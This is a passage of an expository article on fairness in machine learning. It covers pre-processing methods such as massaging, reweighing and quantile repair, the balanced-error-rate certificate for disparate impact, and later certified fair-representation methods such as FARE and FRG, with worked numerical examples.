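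In *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026), the same researchers later turned to attributes that are hard to classify as fair or unfair to use. For example, a postcode used to predict whether a borrower will default correlates with race, but it can also indicate that the town's only large factory is about to close. Blocking the postcode discards both kinds of information. Their method instead estimates a hidden attribute, independent of race, that accounts for the useful part of the postcode's link with default, and lets only this hidden attribute affect the label. Across three data sets with such attributes, it reduced their measure of discrimination by 46 to 80 percent.

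### What happened in the experiments

Kamiran and Calders tested their methods with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided each data set into ten parts, altered nine, trained a classifier on those, and had it predict the labels in the unaltered tenth. They repeated this until every part had been the test set, then calculated accuracy and the discrimination score from all the predictions together. Testing on altered records would have hidden any loss of accuracy caused by the alterations.

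They combined five forms of pre-processing with five classifiers, 25 combinations in all:

- **Pre-processing:** reweighing, uniform sampling, preferential sampling, and massaging with either a naive Bayes or a nearest-neighbour ranker.
- **Classifiers:** naive Bayes, a decision tree, and three nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict the majority label among the 1, 3 or 7 most similar training records.

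The comparison also included the same classifiers trained on unaltered data and on data without the sex column or the attributes most correlated with it. All runs used default settings.

On Census Income, preferential sampling had these effects:

| Classifier | Score without pre-processing | Score with preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nearest neighbours | 17.93 | 0.11 |
| Decision tree | 16.48 | 3.32 |

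Preferential sampling lowered the decision tree's accuracy from 86.05 to 84.3 percent. According to the formula for random changes to predictions, removing the same 13 points of the gap between men's and women's selection rates at random would have lowered accuracy by about 4.2 points, more than twice as much. With the remaining gap of 3.32 points, the tree must select at least 16.6 percent of the men to satisfy the four-fifths rule, which requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8.

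Massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of high accuracy and low discrimination. Reweighing and uniform sampling did somewhat worse, although reweighing kept accuracy high. Nearly all the combinations did better than deleting sex and its proxies. The results were very similar whether or not the classifier could use the sex column when making predictions. Pre-processing also reduced discrimination considerably on the Dutch census and on Communities and Crimes, from around 40 points, with little loss of accuracy.

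Kamiran and Calders also compared their methods with two that change the learning algorithm instead of the data. On Census Income, decision trees with a built-in penalty for discrimination did about as well, and a special version of naive Bayes did worse. Each of these methods works with only one type of classifier, which may not suit the data. The gap of 0.11 points that remained after preferential sampling comes from one of 25 combinations on one data set, so users can't expect the same combination to close the gap as fully on other data.

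All these accuracy figures measure agreement with the original labels. On Census Income the labels record what people earned, so the 1.75-point drop means the tree became worse at predicting income. In hiring data, part of such a drop could come from selecting qualified women whom a prejudiced employer had rejected, and nobody could separate these corrections from real mistakes without knowing the fair labels. Žliobaitė and colleagues similarly attribute their own loss of accuracy to testing on data that still contain discrimination.

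### Why clean data do not guarantee a clean classifier

Most classifiers predict the more likely label for each record, so a group's selection rate is the share of its members whose probability of a favourable label exceeds one half, not the average rate of favourable labels in the training data.

Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, and 30 people in each group have the favourable label. The men's records perfectly predict their labels, but the women's records are all identical. The training data have a discrimination score of zero, but the most accurate classifier has a score of 30 points. It selects 30 men and no women, because each woman has only a 0.3 probability of having the favourable label.

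Any method that equalises only the averages can leave such a difference in spread. The difference may also explain why massaging and preferential sampling did better than reweighing and uniform sampling. Changes near the border can alter which label is in the majority among similar records, and so change a prediction, while extra weight on a record far from the border usually doesn't change any predictions.

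A classifier trained without the protected attribute depends on proxies for that attribute to learn the correction made to the training data. Users therefore have to measure the gap between groups in its predictions to see how much remains.

The causal methods aim to make the label depend only on permitted attributes, which is a stricter property. Two people with the same permitted attributes then have the same probability of the favourable label, so a cut-off gives them the same prediction. But Zheng and colleagues prove their guarantee only for what they call a reasonable classifier, one whose predictions closely follow the probabilities in its training data. A real classifier learns from a limited number of records and may pick up chance patterns that involve sex or race.

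In their 2025 experiments on 196,130 census records, pre-processing reduced their measure of discrimination by 77 percent for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up the effects of the attributes. The reduction was 69 percent for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 59 percent for a neural network. They attribute these differences to stronger models picking up more detailed correlations, including spurious ones.

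Kamiran and Calders found a different pattern with massaging. It worked better with unstable classifiers, whose predictions change a lot when a few training labels change. Decision trees are unstable, while naive Bayes is stable because it pools evidence across all the records. To test this, they massaged the Census Income data with a naive Bayes ranker and trained nearest-neighbour classifiers on it, using every odd number of neighbours k from 1 to 19. A larger k makes the classifier more stable without changing anything else about it.

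The discrimination score and accuracy both rose with k, though the score stayed below 4 points and accuracy between about 80 and 82 percent. Suppose a woman's closest neighbour is one of the women with a massaged label. With k = 1, the classifier copies that label and predicts a high income. With k = 19, perhaps six of her neighbours really had high incomes and massaging changed the labels of two more. Eight out of nineteen is not a majority, so the classifier predicts a low income, and the two changed labels have no effect.

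So the averaging that cancels random errors in the labels also cancels some of the deliberate changes. Kamiran and Calders recommend an unstable classifier when the priority is minimising discrimination, and a stable one when the priority is accuracy.

The two findings are compatible because the methods correct the labels differently. Massaging changes individual labels, and a sensitive classifier follows those changes closely. The causal method redraws all the labels so that they depend on the forbidden attributes only by chance, and a sensitive classifier is more likely to learn such chance patterns in the sample. On COMPAS, a set of 6,130 criminal defendants' records, Zheng and colleagues' 2026 method achieved its smallest reduction in discrimination. They attributed this partly to the data set's small size. When they generated a larger training set from the same estimated distribution,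 the neural network's discrimination fell to a level comparable with their results on the other data.

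## The certificate: testing whether the data could support disparate impact

Feldman and colleagues check for disparate impact by testing the data a company's algorithm uses, without seeing the algorithm itself. If nobody can predict a person's group, A, from their other attributes, X, a classifier that uses only X cannot treat the groups very differently. An auditor can check this by trying to predict A from X, without knowing which outcome the algorithm predicts.

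The auditor has to trust the company not to use A itself. Feldman and colleagues assume this partly because secret use of A would be much harder to detect. Their certificate that classifiers using the data cannot show disparate impact therefore covers only classifiers whose inputs all come from X.

### Measuring how well anyone can guess the group

Accuracy is a poor measure of such guesses. If 95 percent of a company's applicants are white, guessing "white" every time is 95 percent accurate but requires no information about anybody. The balanced error rate (BER) avoids this problem by averaging the error rates in the two groups. If Â is the guess,

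BER = [P(Â = 0 | A = 1) + P(Â = 1 | A = 0)] / 2

A classifier that always guesses "white" is right about every white applicant and wrong about everyone else, so its BER is 0.5, the same as a coin toss. A perfect classifier has a BER of 0. The best BER is never above 0.5, because reversing every guess turns a BER of 0.6 into 0.4.

Suppose we guess that, of the ten job applicants, those who applied for a job in education are women and the rest are men. This misclassifies two of the five women and none of the men, so the BER is 0.2. A program that also learns that the only applicant without a degree is a woman lowers the BER to 0.1. It cannot do better, because the woman it still misclassifies has the same record as two of the men.

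### Why a biased classifier gives the group away

Suppose a classifier selects a share p₀ of the disadvantaged group and a share p₁ of the favoured group. Anyone can turn it into a guesser by reading "selected" as "favoured group" and "rejected" as "disadvantaged group". The guess is wrong for the disadvantaged people whom the classifier selects, a share p₀, and for the favoured people whom it rejects, a share 1 − p₁. So

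BER = (1 + p₀ − p₁) / 2

Now suppose the classifier has disparate impact, so that p₀/p₁ is 0.8 or less. Then p₁ is at least 1.25 · p₀, and substituting this gives

BER ≤ (1 − 0.25 · p₀) / 2 = 1/2 − p₀/8

Every classifier with disparate impact is therefore also a guesser with at most this error. If it selects 20 percent of the women, it must select at least 25 percent of the men, so its BER is at most 0.475. If no guesser based on X has a BER of 0.475 or less, no classifier based on X can select 20 percent of the women and violate the four-fifths rule.

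The proof works for any cut-off. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) states the general form, in which an impact ratio of τ or less means that BER ≤ 1/2 − (p₀/2)(1/τ − 1). With a stricter cut-off of 0.9, the limit is 1/2 − p₀/18.

The equation for BER also shows that the discrimination score, p₁ − p₀, equals 1 − 2 · BER. The score of any classifier using X is therefore at most 1 minus twice the best guesser's BER. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) proves that some classifier reaches this bound. The bound for the ten applicants is 80 points, and the classifier that reaches it selects all five men and the one woman whose record matches theirs.

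Feldman and colleagues also state the converse, that data from which someone can guess A this well must admit disparate impact. Their proof uses the guesser as a decision rule, selecting everyone it assigns to the favoured group, and assumes that this rule selects exactly the share p₀ of the disadvantaged group. Without that assumption, the converse can be false. Suppose X is a yes-or-no attribute that applies to 66 percent of men and 60 percent of women. The best guesser has a BER of 0.47, which is below 0.475. But selecting people with the attribute gives an impact ratio of 0.91, and selecting people without it favours women, with a men-to-women ratio of 0.85. No rule based on this attribute violates the four-fifths rule in either direction.

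A weaker converse always holds. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) shows that a guesser with a BER of ε, used as a decision rule, has an impact ratio of at most 2ε. A BER of 0.4 or less therefore proves that the data can support disparate impact. Between 0.4 and the threshold for certification, the test is inconclusive.

### The procedure

The auditor goes through these steps:

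1. Train a program to guess A from X with as low a BER as possible, and record its error, ε.
2. Estimate β, the selection rate of the disadvantaged group, from the data.
3. Calculate the threshold, 1/2 − β/8.
4. Certify the data if ε is above the threshold.

A high error is good because it means that X contains little information about A. (One sentence in the paper's account of the experiments reverses this.) On Census Income, where 11 percent of the women have the favourable label, the threshold is 0.486, so an auditor can certify the data only if the guesser does barely better than chance. If β is uncertain, Feldman and colleagues advise using the lowest plausible value, since a smaller β raises the threshold and makes the test stricter.

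They propose a support vector machine as the guesser, a classifier that separates two kinds of records with a straight boundary. Ordinary training counts every mistake equally, so they weight each record according to the size of its group to give both groups the same total weight. Finding the boundary with the lowest BER is computationally intractable, so the machine instead minimises the hinge loss, which grows with a record's distance on the wrong side of the boundary and also penalises records only just on the right side.

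Feldman and colleagues think progress in machine learning will help auditors too. A more powerful algorithm may let a company's classifier exploit subtle proxies, but the auditor can use the same algorithm to look for them.

### The test on three data sets

They tried the procedure on three data sets:

- **Ricci:** 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam, from a dispute that reached the US Supreme Court. The data give the rank each person applied for (lieutenant or captain), the oral, written and combined scores, and race. The protected attribute is white or non-white. A combined score of 70 percent made a candidate eligible, and for simplicity the experiments treat everyone eligible as promoted.
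- **German credit:** 1,000 people with 20 attributes each and a good or bad credit rating. The protected attribute is age, split at 25, because Kamiran and Calders had found that this split produced the most discrimination.
- **Census Income:** the same census records as before, with sex as the protected attribute.

They used each original data set and 20 versions of it in which they had moved the two groups' attribute values closer together to varying degrees. On each of the 21 they trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and naive Bayes, first to guess the protected attribute and then to predict the label. They could then compare the BER of the guesses with the impact ratio of the predictions.

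When the BER was above the threshold and the data was certified, the impact ratio was almost always at least 0.8 and never far below it. Feldman and colleagues attribute the few false certificates, all borderline, to error in the estimate of β. Many uncertified combinations of data and classifier also had ratios above 0.8, which is consistent with the test because a certificate covers every possible classifier, and a particular classifier may happen to be fair on uncertified data. Each uncertified version of the data had at least one classifier with a ratio close to 0.8 or below it.

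The experiments were not very demanding, though. The same three fairly simple algorithms did both the guessing and the predicting, so a weak auditor never faced a company with a stronger algorithm. Training also gave favourable and unfavourable labels equal weight. This raises selection rates on data where few people have the favourable label, and the theorem gives the most protection when selection rates are high. Preparing the data removed every attribute whose categories have no natural order, including the family relationship attribute in Census Income, an obvious proxy for sex.

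One result also suggests that the guesser sometimes missed information. In several versions of Census Income, naive Bayes guessed sex no better than chance, yet the impact ratio of its income predictions still improved from one version to the next. If X had contained no information about sex, the ratio would have been 1 in every version.

### Classifiers that select few people

The certificate covers only classifiers that select at least a share β of the disadvantaged group. Suppose 2 percent of the men and 1 percent of the women have a certain flag in their records, and nothing else in the data differs between the sexes. The best way to guess sex from the data is to label everyone with the flag a man and everyone else a woman, which gives a BER of (1 + 0.01 − 0.02)/2 = 0.495. This is above the threshold of 0.475 for β = 0.2, so the auditor certifies the data. But a company that selects only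 people with the flag has an impact ratio of 0.5, and the certificate doesn't cover it because it selects only 1 percent of the women.

A certificate in effect limits the difference between the selection rates, while the four-fifths rule concerns their ratio. If the best BER is 0.475, no classifier can have a discrimination score above 5 points. What 5 points mean for the ratio depends on how many people the classifier selects:

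| Women selected | Most men it can select | Lowest possible impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.91 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.67 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 6% | 0.17 |

To guarantee the four-fifths rule, the selection rate for women, β, has to be at least four times the largest possible gap between men's and women's selection rates. An auditor usually estimates β from past decisions, so the certificate can stop being valid even if the data stay the same. If a bank used to approve 20 percent of women and now approves 5 percent, a certificate based on the old rate no longer applies.

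Feldman and colleagues warn that the bound becomes vacuous as β approaches zero, and that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the disadvantaged group without hiring them, which would lower their selection rate. If it then selects 1 percent of the women and 2 percent of the men, the BER is 0.495, which is very hard to distinguish from chance. Using the correct β of 0.01 would raise the threshold to 0.49875, and the auditor would rightly refuse the certificate. But telling 0.495 from 0.49875 with reasonable confidence takes about 2,100 people in each group, even if the auditor already knows which flag to look at.

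Menon and Williamson show how to remove β from the test by weighting the two kinds of error differently. For the four-fifths rule, the weights are

weighted error = (5/9) · p₀ + (4/9) · (1 − p₁)

The weighted error is below 4/9 exactly when 5 · p₀ is less than 4 · p₁, that is, when the impact ratio is below 0.8, whatever the selection rates. A rule that selects nobody has a weighted error of exactly 4/9, so the auditor only has to check whether any guesser has a lower error. The flag's error is 0.441, which is below 4/9 (about 0.444), so the data do not pass.

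Hardly any real data set would pass a test that covers every possible selection rule. A company could select only the people with one particular combination of attribute values, so the data fail if any combination is more than 1.25 times as common among men as among women. With a dozen attributes, most combinations occur only a few times, so some will almost certainly be that uneven. A useful certificate therefore has to state the lowest selection rate it covers.

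### When the auditor's guesser is not the best one

The proof is about the best possible guesser, but the auditor has only the one the program found. If a better one exists, the auditor may certify data that can support disparate impact.

Suppose X consists of two yes-or-no questions. Half of the men answer yes to both and half answer no to both. Half of the women answer yes only to the first and half answer yes only to the second. The two answers together determine a person's sex, but no straight line separates the men from the women. A linear support vector machine that minimises the hinge loss gives both answers zero weight and predicts the same sex for everyone, so its BER is 0.5 and the auditor certifies the data. Yet a company could use a small decision tree to select all the men and none of the women.

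Replacing the guesser with a list of direct comparisons, such as whether men and women have the same average age, average education and share of graduates, does not help. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list is enough. If the distributions of X differ at all, the two groups can match on every item in the list and still differ on some further comparison. Lengthening a well-chosen list leaves less room for hidden differences, but some always remains. In the example with the two questions, half of each sex answers yes to each question, so an auditor who compares the questions one at a time finds no difference.

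A certificate can also be limited to one type of classifier. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) transforms the data so that no logistic regression classifier can extract more than a set amount of information about the protected attribute. This can be proved because logistic regression has a single best solution, which an ordinary optimiser can find. The guarantee is useful when one organisation controls both the data and the classifier, but it offers no protection when the data go to a company that may use a neural network.

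### Error from limited data

Even a perfect guesser would give only an estimate, because the auditor has a sample of people and not the whole population. The impact ratio itself has the same problem. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, worked out how much it varies from sample to sample. If the two groups have n₀ and n₁ people, the standard error of the ratio R is approximately

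R · √[ (1 − p₀)/(n₀ · p₀) + (1 − p₁)/(n₁ · p₁) ]

and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side. They applied this method to labels and predictions in several data sets:

| Data | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Census Income labels, by sex | 0.36 | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| Census Income labels, by origin | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.64 |
| Logistic regression on Census Income, by sex | 0.25 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
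| The same without the protected attributes | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.31 |
| German credit labels, by origin | 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.87 |

On Census Income the intervals are narrow, and they confirm that logistic regression widened the gap already present in the labels and that deleting the protected attributes made no significant difference. On German credit the ratio is below 0.8, which counts as disparate impact under the definition of Feldman and colleagues. But the interval contains 0.8, and Besse and colleagues conclude that these data cannot be used to show discrimination. The data cannot rule it out either, so the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof.

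The firefighters' data set is far smaller, with 118 people, and the experiments kept a third of them for testing. If 10 of 20 white candidates and 8 of 20 others had passed, the ratio would be 0.8, with an interval from about 0.25 to 1.35. In a test set of that size, a ratio close to the 0.8 threshold is weak evidence for or against any certificate.

### Certificates that hold for finite samples

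These intervals apply to one set of decisions at a time, while a certificate has to cover every classifier that anyone might train. Later researchers pursued such certificates in fair representation learning, where one organisation transforms the data and others train any classifiers they like on the result. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) argues that a practical certificate must meet five requirements. It must hold with high probability for the actual sample, and it must hold for a sample of limited size. It must not depend on assumptions about the distribution of the data or about the type of classifier. Someone must also have calculated it on real data and obtained a limit below 100 points, the largest possible gap.

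They found that earlier work always missed at least one of these. The best guesser picks the group where a given record is more common. With many detailed attributes, nearly every record is unique, so nobody can estimate how common it is in each group. Most earlier methods trained a neural network to approximate the best guesser, with no guarantee that it came close.

FARE makes the problem manageable by sorting everyone into a small number of cells and replacing each person's attributes with a typical record for the cell. All later classifiers have to treat people in the same cell alike. Suppose there are three cells, with these shares of each group:

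| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Women | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The largest possible gap is the sum, over all cells, of the larger of the two groups' shares, minus 1. Here it is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.1, or 10 points, which a classifier reaches by selecting everyone in cell 1. The formula gives this maximum without a search over classifiers.

The shares are still estimates, so Jovanović and colleagues replace them with upper limits. They calculate one limit for the overall shares of the two groups, one for the mix of groups in each cell, and one for how common the cells are. They base the cell limits on people they did not use to define the cells, because chance patterns in the sample would otherwise distort the result. All the limits hold at the same time with 95 percent confidence.

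This caution makes the certified limit loose when cells are small. Suppose half the people in the data are women, and a cell contains 50 women and 50 men. The true share of women in that cell could plausibly be as high as 60 percent. If every cell looked like this, the certified limit would be about 20 points, even though the data show no difference between men and women. Lowering the limit to 5 points, which guarantees the four-fifths rule at a selection rate of 20 percent, would take about 1,500 people in every cell. Using fewer, larger cells tightens the certificate but discards more of the information a classifier needs.

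FARE defines the cells with a decision tree, choosing splits to separate people with different labels while keeping the mix of men and women in each branch as even as possible. A setting determines how much each aim counts. On census income data, its best accuracy was at most about 1.5 points lower than with no transformation.

On a transformed set of health records, with age as the protected attribute, Jovanović and colleagues trained a classifier with a gap of 26.2 points and certified that no classifier could exceed 39.1. They then trained 24 others on the same data, half of them to discriminate as much as possible, and all stayed below the limit. Some of the classifiers trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the first one, so testing a single classifier would have underestimated how much others could discriminate.

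The limits are valid but often too high to be useful under the four-fifths rule. For five other predictions from the health records, with the measured gap kept below 5 points, FARE's certified limits ranged from 12 to 57 points. Even a 12-point limit guarantees an impact ratio of 0.8 only if the classifier selects at least 48 percent of the disadvantaged group. FARE also has to use some label to produce its cells. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) also trains the tree to put people with similar attributes in the same cell, so that the cells depend less on one label.

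Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the user choose the limit on the gap and the confidence level in advance. Their method, FRG, transforms the data with a neural network, trains a guesser, and then tests the guesser on people who were not in its training data. If the upper end of the confidence interval for the gap is within the limit, FRG releases the transformed data. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It does not try again with the same test data, because someone who keeps trying will eventually pass by luck. Anyone who alters data a little at a time and repeats the BER test until it gives a certificate runs the same risk.

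Researchers tested FRG on Census Income with gap limits of 4 to 16 points and 90 percent confidence. On this and two other data sets, its gaps stayed within the limit in at least 90 percent of runs, and it found a solution at least as often. FARE also stayed within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than those limits. Several other methods met the limit on validation data but exceeded it on new data.

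FRG gets tighter limits than FARE partly because its proof assumes access to the best possible guesser, an assumption FARE doesn't need. In practice, FRG uses a trained model instead, as does the procedure of Feldman and colleagues. Even FRG's tightest limit on Census Income, a gap of 4 points in selection rates, doesn't guarantee that a classifier meets the four-fifths rule. With that gap, the classifier must select at least 16 percent of the women to meet the rule, but only 11 percent of them have the favourable label.

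### What equal selection rates leave open

If an auditor could establish that the best BER is exactly 0.5, that would mean every classifier selects the same share of both groups. When the groups' rates of favourable labels differ, equal selection forces some errors, and *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) points out that all of these errors may fall on one group.

Asking for equal error rates as well would leave nothing to learn from. Matsui Smola and Smola prove this for any transformed attribute Z. Suppose Z has the same distribution among men and women with the favourable label, and also among men and women with the unfavourable one. The distribution of Z in a group whose rate of favourable labels is r is then

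r · P(Z | Y = 1) + (1 − r) · P(Z | Y = 0)

Suppose r is 30 percent for men and 11 percent for women. If P(Z | Y) is the same for both groups, they can have the same distribution of Z only if P(Z | Y = 1) equals P(Z | Y = 0), which makes Z useless for predicting Y. A perfect certificate is therefore compatible with a useful classifier only if the classifier's false positive or false negative rate differs between men and women.

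### New applicants

All these certificates assume that future applicants resemble the people in the sample. Suppose 10 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women in a company's records have a welding qualification. The company then advertises at a technical college where most of the students are men, and among its new applicants 30 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women have the qualification. A classifier that selects qualified welders had an impact ratio of 1 on the old data but has a ratio of 0.33 on the new applicants, although the auditor made no mistake.

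*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that this weakness is unavoidable. Nobody can guarantee that transformed data is fair without access to the distribution of the people the classifier will be used on. Loan applicants, for example, differ between banks, branches, dates and the amounts requested. Luo and colleagues note that their guarantee still holds when the label changes, because it does not depend on labels, but they leave changes in X and A to future work.

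*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) provides guarantees for a narrower kind of change, in the mix of groups. It defines a classifier as fair if its predictions remain stable when that mix changes. For selection rates, this is another form of the discrimination score, the gap between the groups' rates. If a classifier selects 25 percent of men and 20 percent of women, raising the share of men among applicants from 50 to 60 percent raises the overall selection rate by half a point. If both groups were selected at the same rate, the overall rate would not change. The guarantees hold over a range of group mixes, so the user does not have to know in advance which one will occur. The welders are a different case because the men themselves changed, and an auditor would have to test the new applicants' data.

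## The repair: giving every group the same distribution of an attribute

If a data set fails the test, its owner can alter it until it passes. Feldman and colleagues describe a repair that changes the values in X so that they have the same distribution in every group. The repair works on one numerical attribute at a time, such as a test score.

### Rank first, then a new value

The repair takes two steps for each person:

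1. Find the person's rank within their own group, for example level with or ahead of 80 percent of the women.
2. Look up the value at that rank in every group, and give the person the median of these values.

The quantile function does the looking up. If F(x) is the share of a group with a value of x or less, the quantile function F⁻¹(u) works in the opposite direction. It takes a share u and returns the value that this share of the group does not exceed, so F⁻¹(0.5) is the group's median. For a person in group a with the value x,

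repaired value = median, over all groups g, of F_g⁻¹(F_a(x))

With two groups, the median is the midpoint of the two values.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores. Women's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's follow one with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups' scores have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so they have the same rank and both get the midpoint of their scores, 625. The paper places them at the 95th percentile, but two standard deviations above the mean is about the 97.7th. The true 95th percentiles are about 714 for women and 482 for men, and the repair changes both to about 598.

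Men are the disadvantaged group in this example. An employer who hires everyone with at least 500 points would hire 69 percent of the women and 2 percent of the men. Using the same cut-off on the repaired scores, the employer would hire 37 percent of each group.

Any classifier has a discrimination score of zero when its inputs have the same distribution in both groups, whether or not it uses a cut-off. Even a rule that selects people with scores from 500 to 510 or above 700 selects the same share of men and women. The lowest possible BER for guessing sex from the repaired score is 0.5.

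The repair also preserves the order within each group, because a higher score gives a higher rank, which gives a higher repaired score. An employer who wants the ten highest-scoring women gets the same ten as before. The order between the groups does change. A woman with 600 points gets 512.5, so she now ranks behind the man with 500, who gets 625.

For a single attribute, the repair has the same effect as setting a separate cut-off for each group. Selecting everyone with a repaired score of at least 500 means selecting women who originally scored at least 583 and men who originally scored at least 417. Both methods require knowing a person's protected attribute A when the decision is made.

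### Why the median

Other common distributions would also make the groups indistinguishable. Giving everyone a score of 475 would do it, but would destroy all the information in the test. Feldman and colleagues want the common distribution that is closest to the original ones, and they measure closeness by the earthmover distance. This is the smallest average change in people's values that turns one distribution into another, as if one were moving a heap of earth into a new shape. For a single attribute the cheapest way is to match people of equal rank, so

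distance between groups 0 and 1 = ∫ |F₀⁻¹(u) − F₁⁻¹(u)| du, for u from 0 to 1

In the example, the distance is about 150 points. At each rank, the median minimizes the total distance to the groups' values, so the distribution built from these medians minimizes the total distance to the groups' distributions.

With only two groups, though, the midpoint is not the only target that meets this criterion. Lowering all the women's scores to the men's distribution changes scores by 150 points in total, and so does moving each group 75 points towards the other. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* breaks the tie by squaring the distances and weighting them by group size. The unique target is then the weighted average of the values at each rank. If a quarter of the test takers were women, the woman with 750 and the man with 500 would both get 0.25 × 750 + 0.75 × 500 = 562.5.

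The same paper proves an upper limit on the accuracy lost through the repair, assuming that people with similar values have similar probabilities of the favourable label. The limit grows with the distance that the values move. Using the weighted average as the target makes the limit as low as possible, which is a reason to choose it. But the actual loss may be much smaller than the limit, so another target might lose less accuracy.

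### Small samples and tied values

The repair makes the groups' distributions exactly equal when they are smooth curves, but it may not when the data cover a limited number of people. Suppose two women have 500 and 700 points and three men have 300, 400 and 500. The woman with 500 represents the lower half of the women, so her counterparts are the man with 300 and half of the man with 400. If each person's new score is a weighted average of their own score and those of their counterparts, the women get 400 and 560 and the men get 380, 480 and 580. No woman shares a score with any man, so everyone's sex can still be determined from their new score.

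*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* solves this by splitting people into several weighted records, one for each counterpart. The woman with 500 points becomes two records, one with 380 points and two-thirds of her weight, and one with 440 points and the remaining third. Both groups then have the same four scores with the same weights. Feldman and colleagues instead sort each group into as many equal-sized buckets as the smallest group has members, and give everyone in a bucket the same value. On Census Income, each bucket holds about two men for each woman.

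Ties are a harder problem. Suppose 66 percent of men and 60 percent of women answer yes to a question. If a repair gives the same new answer to everyone who shares a gender and an original answer, it can make the two distributions equal only by giving everyone the same answer. The alternative is to change some people's answers at random.

### Partial repair

Because a full repair is likely to make the data less useful for prediction, Feldman and colleagues also offer a partial one. Its strength, λ, runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a full repair. One version moves people through values:

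new value = (1 − λ) · original value + λ · fully repaired value

At λ = 0.5, the woman with 750 points gets 687.5 and the man with 500 gets 562.5. The table also shows what happens to an employer's hiring with a cut-off of 500:

| λ | Woman with 750 | Man with 500 | Women hired | Men hired | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 500 | 69.1% | 2.3% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 687.5 | 562.5 | 55.7% | 15.9% | 0.29 |
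| 0.9 | 637.5 | 612.5 | 41.1% | 32.7% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 625 | 625 | 36.9% | 36.9% | 1.00 |

The ratio at λ = 0.9 is 0.796 before rounding, so even this repair narrowly fails the four-fifths rule. This version keeps the order within each group and moves each group's distribution exactly a fraction λ of the earthmover distance to the target.

The other version lists, in order, the values that the groups have at a person's rank, and moves the person part of the way along the list towards its middle. With many groups, the list has many positions to stop at. With two groups, the list for our two people contains only 500 and 750. Because the formula rounds to a position on the list, λ = 0.5 gives both people the same score, so the formula has no halfway repair for two groups.

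In their experiments, Feldman and colleagues instead moved each person along a list of the attribute's valid values. Suppose the scores that occur from 500 to 625 are 500, 520, 540, 580 and 625. The man is four steps from his fully repaired score, so λ = 0.5 moves him two steps, to 540. This version produces only valid values, which matters for an attribute such as number of children, but it can change the order of people within a group.

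### What a partial repair guarantees

For the version that moves people through ranks, Feldman and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that fairness rises with λ. Formally, they expect the repaired data to be f(λ)-fair for some monotone function f, meaning that any method of guessing the group from the data has a BER above f(λ).

In the version that shifts each person's value part of the way toward the common distribution, the groups can remain perfectly distinguishable even when λ is large. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* gives an example of this kind. Suppose women's scores are spread evenly from 500 to 600 and men's from 0 to 100. At λ = 0.5, women's scores run from 375 to 475 and men's from 125 to 225. At λ = 0.8, women's run from 300 to 400 and men's from 200 to 300, so a cut-off of 300 still selects every woman and no man. The groups overlap only when λ exceeds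 0.8. To keep the gap in selection rates below 5 points for every possible classifier, which ensures the four-fifths rule is met at a selection rate of 20 percent, λ has to exceed 0.99.

The gap in selection rates, averaged over all cut-offs, does fall steadily as λ rises. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) applies the same partial repair to a trained model's scores and proves that this average shrinks to exactly 1 − λ times its original size. In the example, every cut-off from 100 to 500 separates the groups completely before the repair, but only those from 225 to 375 do at λ = 0.5, and only 300 does at λ = 0.8. The worst gap stays the same, however, and a company that chooses its own cut-off may end up with it.

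*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* proposes a random repair, in which each person gets the fully repaired value with probability λ and otherwise keeps the original one. No classifier can then have a discrimination score above 1 − λ, so λ = 0.95 guarantees a gap of at most 5 percentage points. The drawback is that chance decides how a person's record changes. At λ = 0.5, one woman with a score of 750 may keep it while another with the same score drops to 625.

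### How much accuracy the repair costs

Feldman and colleagues measured the cost on the three data sets they had used to test the certificate. Their measure of usefulness is 1 − BER for predicting the label, also called balanced accuracy, so 50 percent is chance level. With a support vector machine as the classifier, a full repair had these effects:

| Data set | Before repair | After full repair |
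|---|---|---|
| Census Income | about 74% | about 72% |
| German credit | about 72% | about 50% |

All three data sets, including the firefighters' exam, had an impact ratio below 0.8 before the repair, and the repair could raise it above 0.8. On German credit, a full repair removed all of the classifier's predictive ability. Feldman and colleagues suspect that this steep loss is inherent in the credit ratings, since other fairness methods led to a similar one. The two versions of partial repair gave similar results.

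Some partly repaired data sets led to impact ratios above 1, meaning the classifier selected a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of the other group. Feldman and colleagues consider these cases unfair to the majority. The test sets for German credit and the firefighters were small enough that chance alone could push a ratio above 1.

They also compared the repair with three earlier methods, and report that for any level of fairness they could find a partly repaired version of German credit or Census Income that gave higher accuracy. Part of that lead comes from their logistic regression, which beat the one in the earlier work even on unrepaired data, perhaps because they gave favourable and unfavourable labels equal weight in training.

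### Later comparisons

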